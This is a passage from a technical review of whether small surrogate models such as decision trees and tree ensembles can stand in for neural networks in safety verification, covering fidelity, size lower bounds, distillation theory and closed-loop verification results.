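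The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. Chlenski and colleagues recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in that preference. They call this change an attribution because it shows how much the answer depended on the deleted sentence. For every pair of models, they computed the squared correlation between the two models' predictions and between their attributions. The table gives the median over all pairs.

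| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all tests, models agreed more in predictions than in attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. But the difference nearly disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are right. Much of the agreement in predictions therefore came from both models answering correctly, an effect that Stanton and colleagues controlled for. The last two rows probably exaggerate the reversal, because restricting the questions leaves less variation in the predictions to correlate.

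The attributions still do not agree well. Repeating the measurements gave a correlation of at least 0.913, so random variation explains little of the shortfall. This is a problem for properties that compare a model's outputs on two inputs, such as a requirement that deleting an irrelevant sentence never changes the answer. Whether a model satisfies such a property depends on its attributions, and two models can give the same answer to every original question while only one satisfies the property.

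Similar internals were no better a guide to attributions. The models' attention patterns, which show how heavily a model weights each part of the text, had a median agreement of 0.904, but one model's patterns explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions.

Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o, and its accuracy varied between cases. In the third of cases where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. In the remaining cases, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

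### Why safety properties are the hard case

Fidelity is an average, so each region of inputs counts only in proportion to how often it appears in the sample. Safety can depend on regions that rarely appear. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar point about high-stakes decisions in general, where even one false positive or false negative may be unacceptable.

Choosing the surrogate with the higher fidelity can lead an engineer to a safety proof that doesn't hold for the network. Suppose a network violates a safety property on one input in 10,000. If a surrogate reproduces these violations but disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, all of them harmless, its fidelity is 99% and a verifier that checks it can find the fault. A second surrogate has 99.99% fidelity because it differs from the network only on the violations, where it acts safely. The verifier can prove that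 this surrogate is safe, even though the network is not.

Extracted surrogates also tend to leave out rare violations. Adding a branch for one input in 10,000 barely improves a tree's match to the network, and a limit on the tree's size makes such a branch even less likely. Without it, the tree gives those inputs the same output as their neighbours, which is usually the safe one. Testing the network beforehand makes the problem worse, because engineers repair the common faults first, and those that remain are mostly in regions that a random sample rarely reaches. VIPER partly counteracts this by giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, but it has to visit those states and estimate the harm correctly.

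Testing more inputs helps only slowly, because a sample with no disagreements bounds how often the surrogate and the network disagree but does not show on which inputs they do. Someone can also choose a surrogate that looks better than the network, even if the surrogate has a high fidelity score.

### Finding faults without certifying the network

A surrogate can help people find faults in a neural network even if it doesn't certify the network. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents TRUSTEE, a tool for operators who want to know whether a model that detects attacks or classifies internet traffic has learned something sensible. Jacobs and colleagues don't accept Rudin's remedy of training an interpretable model instead, which they consider generally impractical in their field.

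TRUSTEE trains a decision tree on part of the data, labelled with the original model's outputs. It finds inputs that the tree gets wrong, adds them to the training data with the model's outputs, and repeats. It then prunes the tree with the highest fidelity, keeping only the few branches that classify the most inputs. TRUSTEE runs this whole process several times on different samples and returns the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others. An expert then checks this tree for rules that make no sense.

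One neural network had learned to tell virtual private network (VPN) traffic from ordinary traffic. The tree extracted from it had a fidelity of 1.00 and used only three of the network's 748 input bytes. Some of these bytes held parts of the hardware addresses of the machines used to record the data, which are unrelated to whether traffic goes through a VPN.

Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree predicted that the network would misclassify every altered sample. When the network's accuracy didn't change, they altered longer stretches of bytes. The table shows the share of samples the network still recognised, averaged over the two classes.

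| Bytes altered | Samples recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| The three used by the tree | 95.6% |
| 32 to 63 | 86.1% |
| 0 to 63 | 75.7% |
| 0 to 127 | 55.5% |

When the first 128 bytes were altered, the network did little better than guessing. The tree had correctly indicated that the network relied on irrelevant details near the start of the data, but it was wrong about which ones, because the network could use others instead. A proof about how the tree responds to the three bytes it used would not have held for the network, even though the tree's fidelity was 1.00.

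Another tree, with a fidelity of 0.99, came from an intrusion-detection model. The tree recognised port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open services, by the absence of a second packet. Jacobs and colleagues tested the original model on traffic from their own campus, where most port scans contained a second packet. The model recognised only 14% of the scans and missed all 1,344 attempts to overload a service with traffic.

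Jacobs and colleagues state that finding such a fault proves that a model can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't prove that it can. But the VPN case shows that someone still has to confirm each fault on the original model, as with any counterexample from a surrogate.

Pruning also limits which faults an expert will see. Jacobs and colleagues cut the tree for a model that detects 13 kinds of attack from 899 nodes to three branches so that a person could read it. They argue that branches that few inputs reach often reflect quirks of the training data and can be ignored when explaining a model's main decisions. That is reasonable for finding common shortcuts, but a rare safety violation would most likely be in one of the branches they removed.

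## Whether small, close surrogates exist and can be found

A surrogate must be small and close to the network, but what counts as close depends on whether the user wants to deploy it, transfer a proof or rely on measured agreement. For some networks, no small surrogate of the chosen kind is close in any of these senses. For others, a good surrogate exists but the usual algorithms fail to find it.

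### Parity has no small tree

The parity of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise, so flipping any one bit changes it. Suppose a decision tree tests one bit at each node, and one of its paths reaches a leaf without testing bit 7. The inputs at that leaf come in pairs that differ only in bit 7 and so have opposite parity. The leaf gives both inputs in a pair the same answer, so it is wrong on exactly half of its inputs.

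An exact tree therefore has to test all n bits on every path, which takes 2ⁿ leaves. A tree that leaves even one bit untested on every path is right exactly half the time, no better than a coin. Accepting some error barely reduces the size. If L leaves lie at the end of complete paths, each of them covers a single input, and the tree's fidelity over all inputs is at most

1/2 + L/2ⁿ⁺¹.

For parity on 20 bits, a tree needs about 1.03 million leaves to reach 99% fidelity and 1.05 million to be perfect. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) also proves that trees have a constant error rate on parity unless they have exponentially many leaves.

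A small ReLU network computes parity exactly. Let k be the number of bits that are 1. Then

parity = ReLU(k) − 2·ReLU(k − 1) + 2·ReLU(k − 2) − … ± 2·ReLU(k − n + 1).

Each unit after the first reverses the slope, so the output alternates between 0 and 1 as k increases. This takes n hidden units, and *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) also proves that n are enough. For 20 bits, the network uses 20 hidden units, whereas a decision tree needs about a million leaves.

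Parity is an extreme case, and training rarely produces it. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar exact construction with modest weights, but it is mainly about how hard it is to train a network to compute parity. The parity example proves that no method can always extract a small, close tree, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like parity.

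### Size depends on the form of the surrogate

The argument applies only to trees that test one bit at a time. An automaton that reads the bits in order needs two states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". A tree that can compare the number of ones with a threshold needs n tests and n + 1 leaves. Chang and colleagues' exact conversion allows such tests because it branches on weighted sums of the inputs.

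*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) gives a more natural example. The task is to decide whether a graph has a path of at most two edges from its first vertex to its last. A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each vertex using its neighbours, can do this efficiently, but no decision tree of polynomial size can.

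The proof uses graphs in which no edge joins the first vertex to the last, and every other vertex has an edge to exactly one of those two. The answer for all of these graphs is no. If two of them reached the same leaf, some middle vertex would be joined to the first vertex in one graph and to the last in the other. The tree could not have tested either edge, because the test would have separated the two graphs. Adding the missing edge to one of the graphs would therefore change the right answer to yes, but the graph would still reach the same leaf. So each of these graphs needs its own leaf, and with 20 vertices there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 of them.

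But a one-leaf tree that always answers yes is right on 99.7% of random 20-vertex graphs, if each possible edge is present with probability one half. So even a trivial surrogate can have high fidelity here, yet be useless for verifying any property of graphs that lack such a path.

Small networks have limits as surrogates too. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, describe functions of n bits that a network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly. Any network of depth k and width w that also computes them exactly must have w^k at least proportional to 2ⁿ, so a much shallower network must be extremely wide. They note that their proof depends on exact outputs, and that a circuit of polynomial size can compute the outputs to exponentially high precision. A surrogate with zero error can therefore need to be far larger than one with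 a tiny error. Allowing some error does not always permit a much smaller network, however. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) gives a function of d inputs that a network of size proportional to d can compute, but that no network of a lower order of size can approximate uniformly.

### Recovering a tree that the network already computes

Boix-Adserà (2024) argues in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that we shouldn't expect arbitrary networks to distil usefully into simpler models. A positive result therefore has to assume some structure in the network.

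The theory starts from a definition, PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm receives the network f, including its weights, and random inputs from an unknown distribution D. It PAC-distils a class of networks into a class of surrogates if, for every f in the first class and every D, it returns a surrogate g with

P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ δ

with probability at least 1 − γ. PAC-learning, the standard theory of learning from data, has the same goal, but its algorithm sees only the labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) of the sampled inputs. Distillation is never harder, because anyone who has f can compute the labels.

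Learning a surrogate can be much easier when we can query the network than when we only have examples. Suppose f depends on only k of its d input bits. Researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of d^k steps, which is 10 billion for 5 relevant bits out of 100. With queries, the exponent on d no longer grows with k, though the number of steps still grows with 2^k.

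Distillation needs few samples when the surrogate class can match the network to any accuracy. Boix-Adserà proves that (1/δ)·ln(1/γ) inputs are then enough to get a disagreement rate of at most δ with probability 1 − γ, however large the network. For a disagreement rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, that is about 3,000 inputs. The result doesn't supply a fast algorithm, and it doesn't apply when the class has no accurate surrogate. If the aim is only to find the best surrogate available, no finite number of samples is enough for some pairs of network class and surrogate class.

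For decision trees the obstacle is computation. Finding a small tree that matches a network is NP-hard if the algorithm can only query the network, so Boix-Adserà's algorithm also reads the values of the network's internal units. Write φ(x) for the list of those values on input x. Each node of a tree corresponds to the conditions on the path leading to it, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₄ is 0". The algorithm assumes that the network computes some small tree, and that for every node of that tree there are weights w, of limited total size, such that

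w·φ(x) = 1 if x satisfies the node's conditions, and 0 otherwise.

This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that trained networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of their internal values. There are two phases:

1. Starting from no conditions, the algorithm adds one bit or its negation at a time. For each resulting set of conditions, it tries to fit suitable weights on random inputs and discards the set if the fit is poor.
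2. For each surviving set, it estimates how much more often f returns 1 than 0 on inputs that satisfy the conditions. It then uses dynamic programming to combine surviving sets into the tree that agrees with f most often.

The first phase is manageable because bounded internal values and small weights can represent only a limited number of condition sets. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and internal units and the size of the tree, but it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. The factor 2^r disappears when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

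Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to compute random trees over 100 bits, with five trees at each depth from 2 to 5. When the search kept only 10 condition sets at each step, the recovered depth-5 trees were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. When it kept 1,000, four of the five were right on 100% after rounding and the fifth on 97%. This wider search tried about 540,000 condition sets, or 0.02% of those possible. These experiments support the assumption for networks that have learned a small tree, but they don't show that networks trained on ordinary tasks have learned one.

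Le and Weber extended the method to surrogates that are graph networks, with a small tree as the rule for updating each vertex. The algorithm is efficient only for shallow rules and a fixed number of vertices and rounds. In experiments on six-vertex graphs, the original networks were 100% accurate on the two simplest sets of rules. The surrogates reached about 75% accuracy for rules of depth 2 and 90% for rules of depth 3. At depth 2, one run tried every condition set and still reached only 76%, so a wider search would not have helped. The implementation replaced some exact calculations with sampling, which may explain part of the loss. The assumption may also have failed, since the fitted weights had an average squared error of about 0.2 at depth 2, compared with 0.25 for always answering one half on a yes-or-no feature.

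### When a low disagreement rate becomes equality

PAC-distillation guarantees high fidelity under D but not a worst-case bound, because the definition doesn't restrict which inputs g may get wrong. If D is uniform over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, excluding even a single bad input requires δ below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is impractical because the running time grows with 1/δ.

If f does compute a shallow tree, however, a low enough disagreement rate guarantees that g matches f on every input. Suppose f and g are both trees of depth at most r. If they differ on some input, they differ on every input that reaches the same leaf in each tree. Those two leaves fix at most 2r bits, so for uniformly random inputs the disagreement rate is at least 1/4^r. At depth 5, any rate below 1 in 1,024 means that f and g are identical, so every proof about g holds for f.

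The premise is the weak point, because a network that behaves like a depth-5 tree on all but a handful of inputs doesn't satisfy it, and a sample is unlikely to include those exceptions.

### What replacement costs in control problems

Outside such theory, the evidence consists of measurements of how much performance a surrogate loses. Bastani and colleagues report that their 9,757-node tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Someone who wants to deploy the tree may accept this 4% loss, but they did not prove any properties of this particular tree.

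A tree can also earn a good reward without being close to the network on every input. For example, a simple controller might return the average of d inputs, each between 0 and 1. A tree that tests one input at a time and returns a constant at each leaf needs at least (1/(2ε))^d leaves to stay within ε of this controller everywhere. For an error of 0.05 that is 10^d, so four inputs require at least 10,000 leaves, about twice as many as the half-cheetah tree has. A tree with linear formulas at its leaves needs only one leaf for this controller.

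More flexible tests can make trees much smaller. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) let each node test either one number or the difference between two, such as the horizontal distance from the player to the ball. Trees with 64 of these nodes matched their networks on half-cheetah and a swimming robot, but not on two walking and hopping robots. These networks were not the ones Bastani and colleagues used, so the drop from 9,757 nodes to 64 is not a controlled comparison.

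The 64-node trees matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. Trees that tested single numbers never came close, even with many nodes. Kohler and colleagues also compared VIPER's weighting of important states with plain imitation on the original Atari Pong and found no clear difference for trees of equal size, whereas Bastani and colleagues had reported that the weighting reduced tree size tenfold. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the discrepancy, including the new tests and the way they limited tree size, so VIPER's advantage may depend on the kind of tree.

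### Small trees that are provably the best

When an extracted tree performs badly, either no good tree of that size exists or the extraction algorithm failed to find one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents OMDT, a method that can often determine which. OMDT encodes the control problem and the tree as one optimisation problem. Some variables represent the test at each node and the action at each leaf, and others represent how often the controller takes each action in each state. The solver searches for the tree with the highest reward while computing an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. If the reward of the best tree found equals this limit, the tree is provably optimal.

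Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small problems, using trees with at most seven tests. VIPER's teacher was the best possible policy of any size. The table gives scores for six of the problems, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT, 2 hours | Proved optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | yes |
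| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | no |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | no |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | no |

In the XOR problem, the right action depends on two inputs the way parity depends on two bits. Testing either input alone gives no improvement, so a learner that picks one test at a time has no basis for choosing the right first test. A small tree can solve the problem perfectly, but VIPER did not find it.

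In the frozen lake problems, the controller must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the large lake, the teacher often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree never reached that side, but it used some of its few leaves to imitate the teacher there and had too few left to avoid holes elsewhere. On the small lake, the proof shows that no tree of this size can score above 0.96. An exact copy of the teacher would score 1, so no such tree can copy the teacher in every state the teacher visits.

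OMDT's trees came close to the best possible score on 8 of the 13 problems. This result is more useful for deploying a small tree than for transferring a proof, because a tree can perform well without resembling the network. In 3D navigation, a tool that copies the teacher exactly produced 68 tests, while 7 were enough to perform equally well. OMDT also needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities. It proved optimality on only 7 problems within two hours, and VIPER did much better than OMDT on tic-tac-toe, the largest problem.

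### Images and symbolic inputs

Trees do much worse on images. *Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) reports an accuracy gap of up to 40% between trees and networks on TinyImageNet200, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper's own trees reached 75.30% accuracy on the much larger ImageNet collection, within 2% of networks. But each tree replaced only the final layer of a network, so verifying such a model still requires verifying nearly the whole network.

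The successful game controllers avoid the problem by taking symbols as input. VIPER's Pong tree takes seven numbers extracted from the screen, and Kohler and colleagues took the coordinates of objects directly from the game's memory. Bastani and colleagues defend this choice as reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a symbolic model of the system anyway. They are right about the model, since nobody can state the laws of a bouncing ball in pixels. But if a learned component turns images into symbols, the proof does not cover that component.

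A proof can allow for errors in the symbols if the errors have a known limit. The braking tree brakes below 20 m and the property requires braking below 15 m, so the tree satisfies the property even if every measured distance is up to 5 m too long. With an error of 6 m, an obstacle at 14.5 m can appear to be at 20.5 m, and the car doesn't brake. Bastani and colleagues computed tolerances of this kind, called robustness distances, for the Pong tree, and they range from 0.5 to 2.8.

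Proving the limit is the hard part, because it has to hold for every image the camera might produce, and nobody can write down that set. Geng and colleagues measured the differences between runs of camera-based networks and runs of their surrogates. These differences include the errors made in reading the images, but the resulting guarantee is statistical.

### What would settle the question

The question can be settled for a particular class of networks, such as collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, once people agree on the surrogate's form, the largest size a verifier can handle and the property's margin. A yes would be convincing if researchers proved that the surrogate's error is below the margin for most networks trained for the task. Xiang and Shao came close for ACAS Xu, where the proof of one property carried over to 18 of the 24 safe networks.

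Failing to extract a small, close surrogate doesn't prove that none exists, as the XOR problem shows. For trees that split on one variable at a time, the counting argument for graphs suggests a better test. Each leaf covers a box, so a leaf that contains two input points also contains the smallest box around them. If the network's outputs at two points in that smallest box differ by more than 2ε, no tree with constant leaves can put the original pair in one leaf and stay within ε of the network. If every pair in a large set of input points fails this way, any tree that close needs at least as many leaves as the set has points. Finding such a set requires only running the network.

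If the surrogate itself will be deployed, an upper limit on performance like OMDT's can show that no tree of a given size performs well enough. For networks that take images as input, neither test establishes much until someone has also bounded the errors in converting images into symbols.

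## Whether the surrogate is easier to verify than the network

A small surrogate that is close to the network saves work only if it is also easier to verify. For properties of single decisions, a decision tree is much easier to verify. But most safety properties of controllers concern long runs, and verifying even a small tree over a long run can exhaust the verifier's memory.

### Checking a single decision

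Each leaf of a tree that tests one input variable at a time covers a box, meaning a set of inputs with a lower and an upper limit on each variable. To check a property over a box X, the verifier looks up the output of every leaf whose box overlaps X. If one of these outputs breaks the property, any input in the overlap is a counterexample. Otherwise, the tree satisfies the property.

Two boxes overlap when their ranges overlap on every input, so a tree with L leaves and d inputs takes about L·d comparisons. VIPER's Pong tree, with 385 leaves and seven inputs, takes 2,695. If linear inequalities define X, the verifier solves one linear program per leaf instead. Either way, the time is proportional to the number of leaves, whereas a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases.

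Comparing two trees is also easy. The verifier takes every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and compares their outputs if their boxes overlap. The largest difference it finds is the smallest valid uniform error bound. Two trees the size of the Pong tree have 148,225 pairs of leaves, so the check takes about a million comparisons. An engineer who prunes a verified tree can therefore quickly find out whether the old proofs still hold. Deciding whether a given error bound holds between two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and the method for trees doesn't help to compare a tree with a network.

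### Ensembles of trees

A tree ensemble combines many trees by adding their outputs or taking a vote. Ensembles usually predict better than single trees, but they don't give a short list of cases to check. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so 20 trees with 16 leaves each have about 10²⁴ combinations of leaves. No input can reach most of these combinations, and the difficulty is finding the ones that some input can reach.

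Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, proved that even checking whether a given tree always agrees with an ensemble is NP-hard. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". A simple construction uses one small tree for each of the m clauses, which votes yes when its clause holds, and m − 1 more trees that always vote no. The majority is yes only if all m clauses hold. The list is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the ensemble always agrees with a one-leaf tree that answers no, so a fast way to check agreement would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

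For many practical data sets, an algorithm by Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer found the smallest single tree that computes the same function as an ensemble. This tree can again be checked leaf by leaf, but it may be huge. In the worst case, its depth is the sum of the depths of the original trees, so ten trees of depth 4 could require a tree of depth 40.

As with networks, verifiers can be useful despite the worst case. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) presents one that was practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20, provided the data had few inputs. The number of inputs matters because the trees' thresholds divide the input space into a grid, and the ensemble's output is constant in each cell. With nine thresholds per input, three inputs give 1,000 cells and 20 inputs give 10²⁰.

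*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that can answer a verification question without finishing its search. Veritas looks for the input that maximises a quantity, such as an unsafe action's lead over all other actions, and keeps upper and lower bounds on the maximum as it searches. Once the upper bound on this lead falls below zero, the ensemble can never choose the unsafe action, and the search can stop.

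### Why closed loops are harder

Checking a tree's leaves verifies only single decisions, but verifying a controller also requires tracking how each action affects the next state. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that this problem is undecidable when runs have no time limit, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every tree. The result holds even for a very simple system in which each action is just an amount to add to the state.

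Their proof uses a tree to simulate a two-counter machine, which runs a list of numbered instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another instruction if the counter is zero. No algorithm can always determine whether such a machine will stop. Schilling and colleagues represent the machine with three state variables, one for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The tree tests the third variable to find the current instruction, and the leaf's action carries it out. For example, the action (1, 0, 1) adds 1 to the first counter and moves to the next instruction. For a jump, one more node tests whether the counter is zero. The system reaches its goal exactly when the machine stops, so no verifier can always determine whether the system reaches its goal.

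With a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it using memory polynomial in the problem's size, but it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved that way, including every problem in NP. Schilling and colleagues point out that systems controlled by neural networks can also simulate any computer, so for runs without a time limit, trees have no advantage over networks in worst-case theory.

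Trees have a disadvantage in a closed loop. A network typically gives similar actions in similar states, so a verifier can often track a large set of states together. A tree's action can jump at a threshold, so the verifier has to split a set that crosses one. If every set overlapped the regions of all L leaves at every step, there would be Lᵏ sets after k steps. With three leaves, that is about 7 × 10²³ sets after 50 steps.

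### Following sets of states through a tree

Fortunately, most sets meet only one or two leaves at a time, and the method of Schilling and colleagues relies on this. The controller in their setting reads the state at regular intervals and holds its action until the next reading. A verifier that looks only at the moments of reading may miss a drone that briefly leaves its corridor in between, so they compute the states in continuous time:

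1. Start with the set of all initial states at the top of the tree.
2. At each node, draw the smallest box around the set. If the box lies on one side of the threshold, follow that branch. Otherwise, cut the box at the threshold and follow both branches.
3. For each piece that arrives at a leaf, apply the leaf's action to the system's equations. Compute one set that contains every state during the interval and another that contains every state at its end.
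4. Check the sets against the unsafe states, then send the final sets back to the top of the tree.

The sets in step 3 are polynomials with an interval added to cover the error. Cutting a set replaces it with a box that may contain extra states, and these errors build up over time. Sometimes every new set lies inside sets the verifier has already explored, so no new states can appear and the proof covers runs of any length.

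Schilling and colleagues extracted trees from networks and verified them on four systems.

| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | It stays in its corridor and reaches the end within 30 control intervals |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole stays close to upright forever |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 7 and 9 | Both trees swing the free end to the goal height |
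| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the top within 132 steps |

The cart-pole proof goes much further than the ten steps Bastani and colleagues covered. But the check for new states used only the pole's angle and angular velocity, the two values the tree uses, so the proof doesn't establish a limit on how far the cart travels. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a harder version in which the pole starts hanging down.

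In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often a set of states straddles a threshold. This may explain why a 177-node tree was manageable while a harder task was not.

The quadrotor tree can be roughly compared with the network it was extracted from, which other researchers had already verified. They had to split the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes, for a total of 2.7 to 15.7 hours if run one after another. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree without splitting, in 84 seconds according to their table and 6.5 minutes according to their text. Either time is far shorter, but the tools also differed, and the tool can matter as much as the model. When Schilling and colleagues gave the cart-pole tree to a general tool for systems of this type, it analysed four of the 25 control intervals in 22 seconds and got stuck on the fifth, the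 first interval in which it had to cut a set.

### Tree ensembles and their neural teachers

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* by using the same overall procedure for both kinds of policy. Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions on a list they meet, such as "at least two storage racks are empty". The verifier connects one group to another if the policy's action can lead from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of connections leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe for runs of any length. If there is such a chain but no real run follows it, the verifier adds conditions and tries again.

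Each connection is a question about a single decision, so only the solver for that question has to change. Jain and colleagues used Marabou for networks and Veritas for ensembles. Veritas accepts only box constraints, so they encoded other constraints as extra trees. To require y − x = 3, for example, they add a tree for every pair of values that violates the constraint, and that tree lowers the action's score so much that it can't be the highest. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, this takes 93 extra trees. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but most constraints in these problems involve only a few.

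The experiments covered planning problems, in which a policy stacks blocks, delivers packages or stores aircraft parts for Airbus, and a small robot that has to avoid walls. For the planning problems, ensembles were trained on each network's decisions. Any that proved unsafe in simulation were dropped, and the one with the highest reward was kept. The ensembles nearly always matched the networks in fidelity, reward and how often they reached the goal, except on the Airbus problem, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to train.

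The ensembles were also faster to verify in all but one of the planning comparisons, often by orders of magnitude. Several took only seconds to prove safe, while the verifier timed out on their teachers after 12 hours. The exception was a package-delivery policy whose teacher had hidden layers of only 16 units. The speed again depended on the solver. When Jain and colleagues verified the ensembles with the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, it took at least ten times as long, except that Gurobi kept up on the smallest block-stacking problems.

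The robot example shows how an easy proof about a surrogate can mislead. One of the robot's two networks was unsafe because it could drive the robot into a wall directly ahead. The ensembles trained on that network turned away at the last step, so the verifier proved them safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training, since nothing rewarded the ensembles for differing from the network. They had chosen these ensembles for their high fidelity on 10,000 sampled states. The difference is a lucky improvement if the ensemble is deployed, but anyone who took the proof as evidence about the network would have approved a robot that can hit the wall.

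Jain and colleagues suggest that ensembles often give a better balance between performance and ease of verification where full verification is realistic at all. They present this as a hypothesis that needs much more testing, and their results support it for small problems in which most variables are whole numbers.

### High reward without a proof

If trees are easier to verify than networks, it may be simpler to train a tree directly. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) starts with trees trained by reinforcement learning, without a network, and uses a verifier to improve them. The verifier follows boxes of states through the tree until one reaches an unsafe state. VESPA then traces that box back to earlier states, because no action can help once the failure has happened, such as when the pole has fallen in a pole-balancing task. It retrains the tree, starting half of the practice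 runs from those earlier states, and verifies it again.

They tested this on cart-pole, where a run fails if the pole tips more than about 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track, and on MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. As a control, they repeated the process without starting any runs from the counterexamples.

| | Before retraining | VESPA | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
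| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average reward, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Counterexamples sped up progress on cart-pole, where VESPA reached in two rounds what the control reached in ten. On the mountain car, most of the benefit came from the extra training, since the control also produced 46 safe policies. The 60 mountain car runs started from only six trees, so the success rate may not hold for trees trained in other ways.

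The verifier did not prove any of the cart-pole trees safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so the true number of safe steps may be higher. König and colleagues point out that their proofs cover about nine times as many steps as the ten covered by Bastani and colleagues. Schilling and colleagues proved safety for an unlimited number of steps, but for a tree with three leaves and without any limit on the cart's position. The trees in VESPA have a depth of 7 and can have up to 128 leaves.

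The same experiments show that a tree's reward is a poor guide to its safety. König and colleagues tested six cart-pole trees, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly, each with an average reward of at least 490 out of 500. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27. That tree may not fail at step 28, because the boxes can include states that the system never reaches. But König and colleagues found actual runs in which two of the VIPER trees failed.

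One of those two trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. Failures that rare lower the average reward by at most 0.00006 points, and a test of 1,000 runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding one. An engineer would need about 25 million runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. In cart-pole, the reward at least measures the property that matters, because the controller earns a point for every step until it fails, but in many other tasks a controller can break a safety rule without losing any reward.

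Choosing the surrogate with the highest reward can mean choosing one with a weaker proof. After retraining, VESPA's cart-pole trees had longer proofs than the control's but lower rewards. König and colleagues think the rewards fell because practice runs stopped at step 200, while the reward counts 500 steps. Comparing rewards is still a quick way to discard trees that perform badly, but the remaining tree must still be verified unless the safety requirement is itself a failure rate that tests can measure.

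### Verifying the network directly

A surrogate's advantage also depends on how well verifiers handle the network, and verifiers have improved. Mixed-integer programming is one of the standard ways to verify a network, and according to Vidal and Ferry, its solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to today, partly because of better hardware. Older comparisons can therefore exaggerate how much time a surrogate saves. For example, the timings for VIPER's Pong tree were compared with those of Reluplex, which Marabou has since replaced.

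*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes checks on single decisions as the most mature part of the field. An engineer can write the property to be checked in a standard format and give it to an existing verifier without modelling the system. Splitting the inputs or the ReLUs into cases can still take exponential time, but it often works for small controllers.

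The braking property is of this type. If the braking network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each unit switches between active and inactive at no more than one distance, so the network's output has at most 101 straight pieces. A verifier can check these one by one and would find the gap between 9 and 10 m without a tree. When a verifier can settle a property directly, as it can here, a surrogate only adds the problem of transferring the proof to the network.

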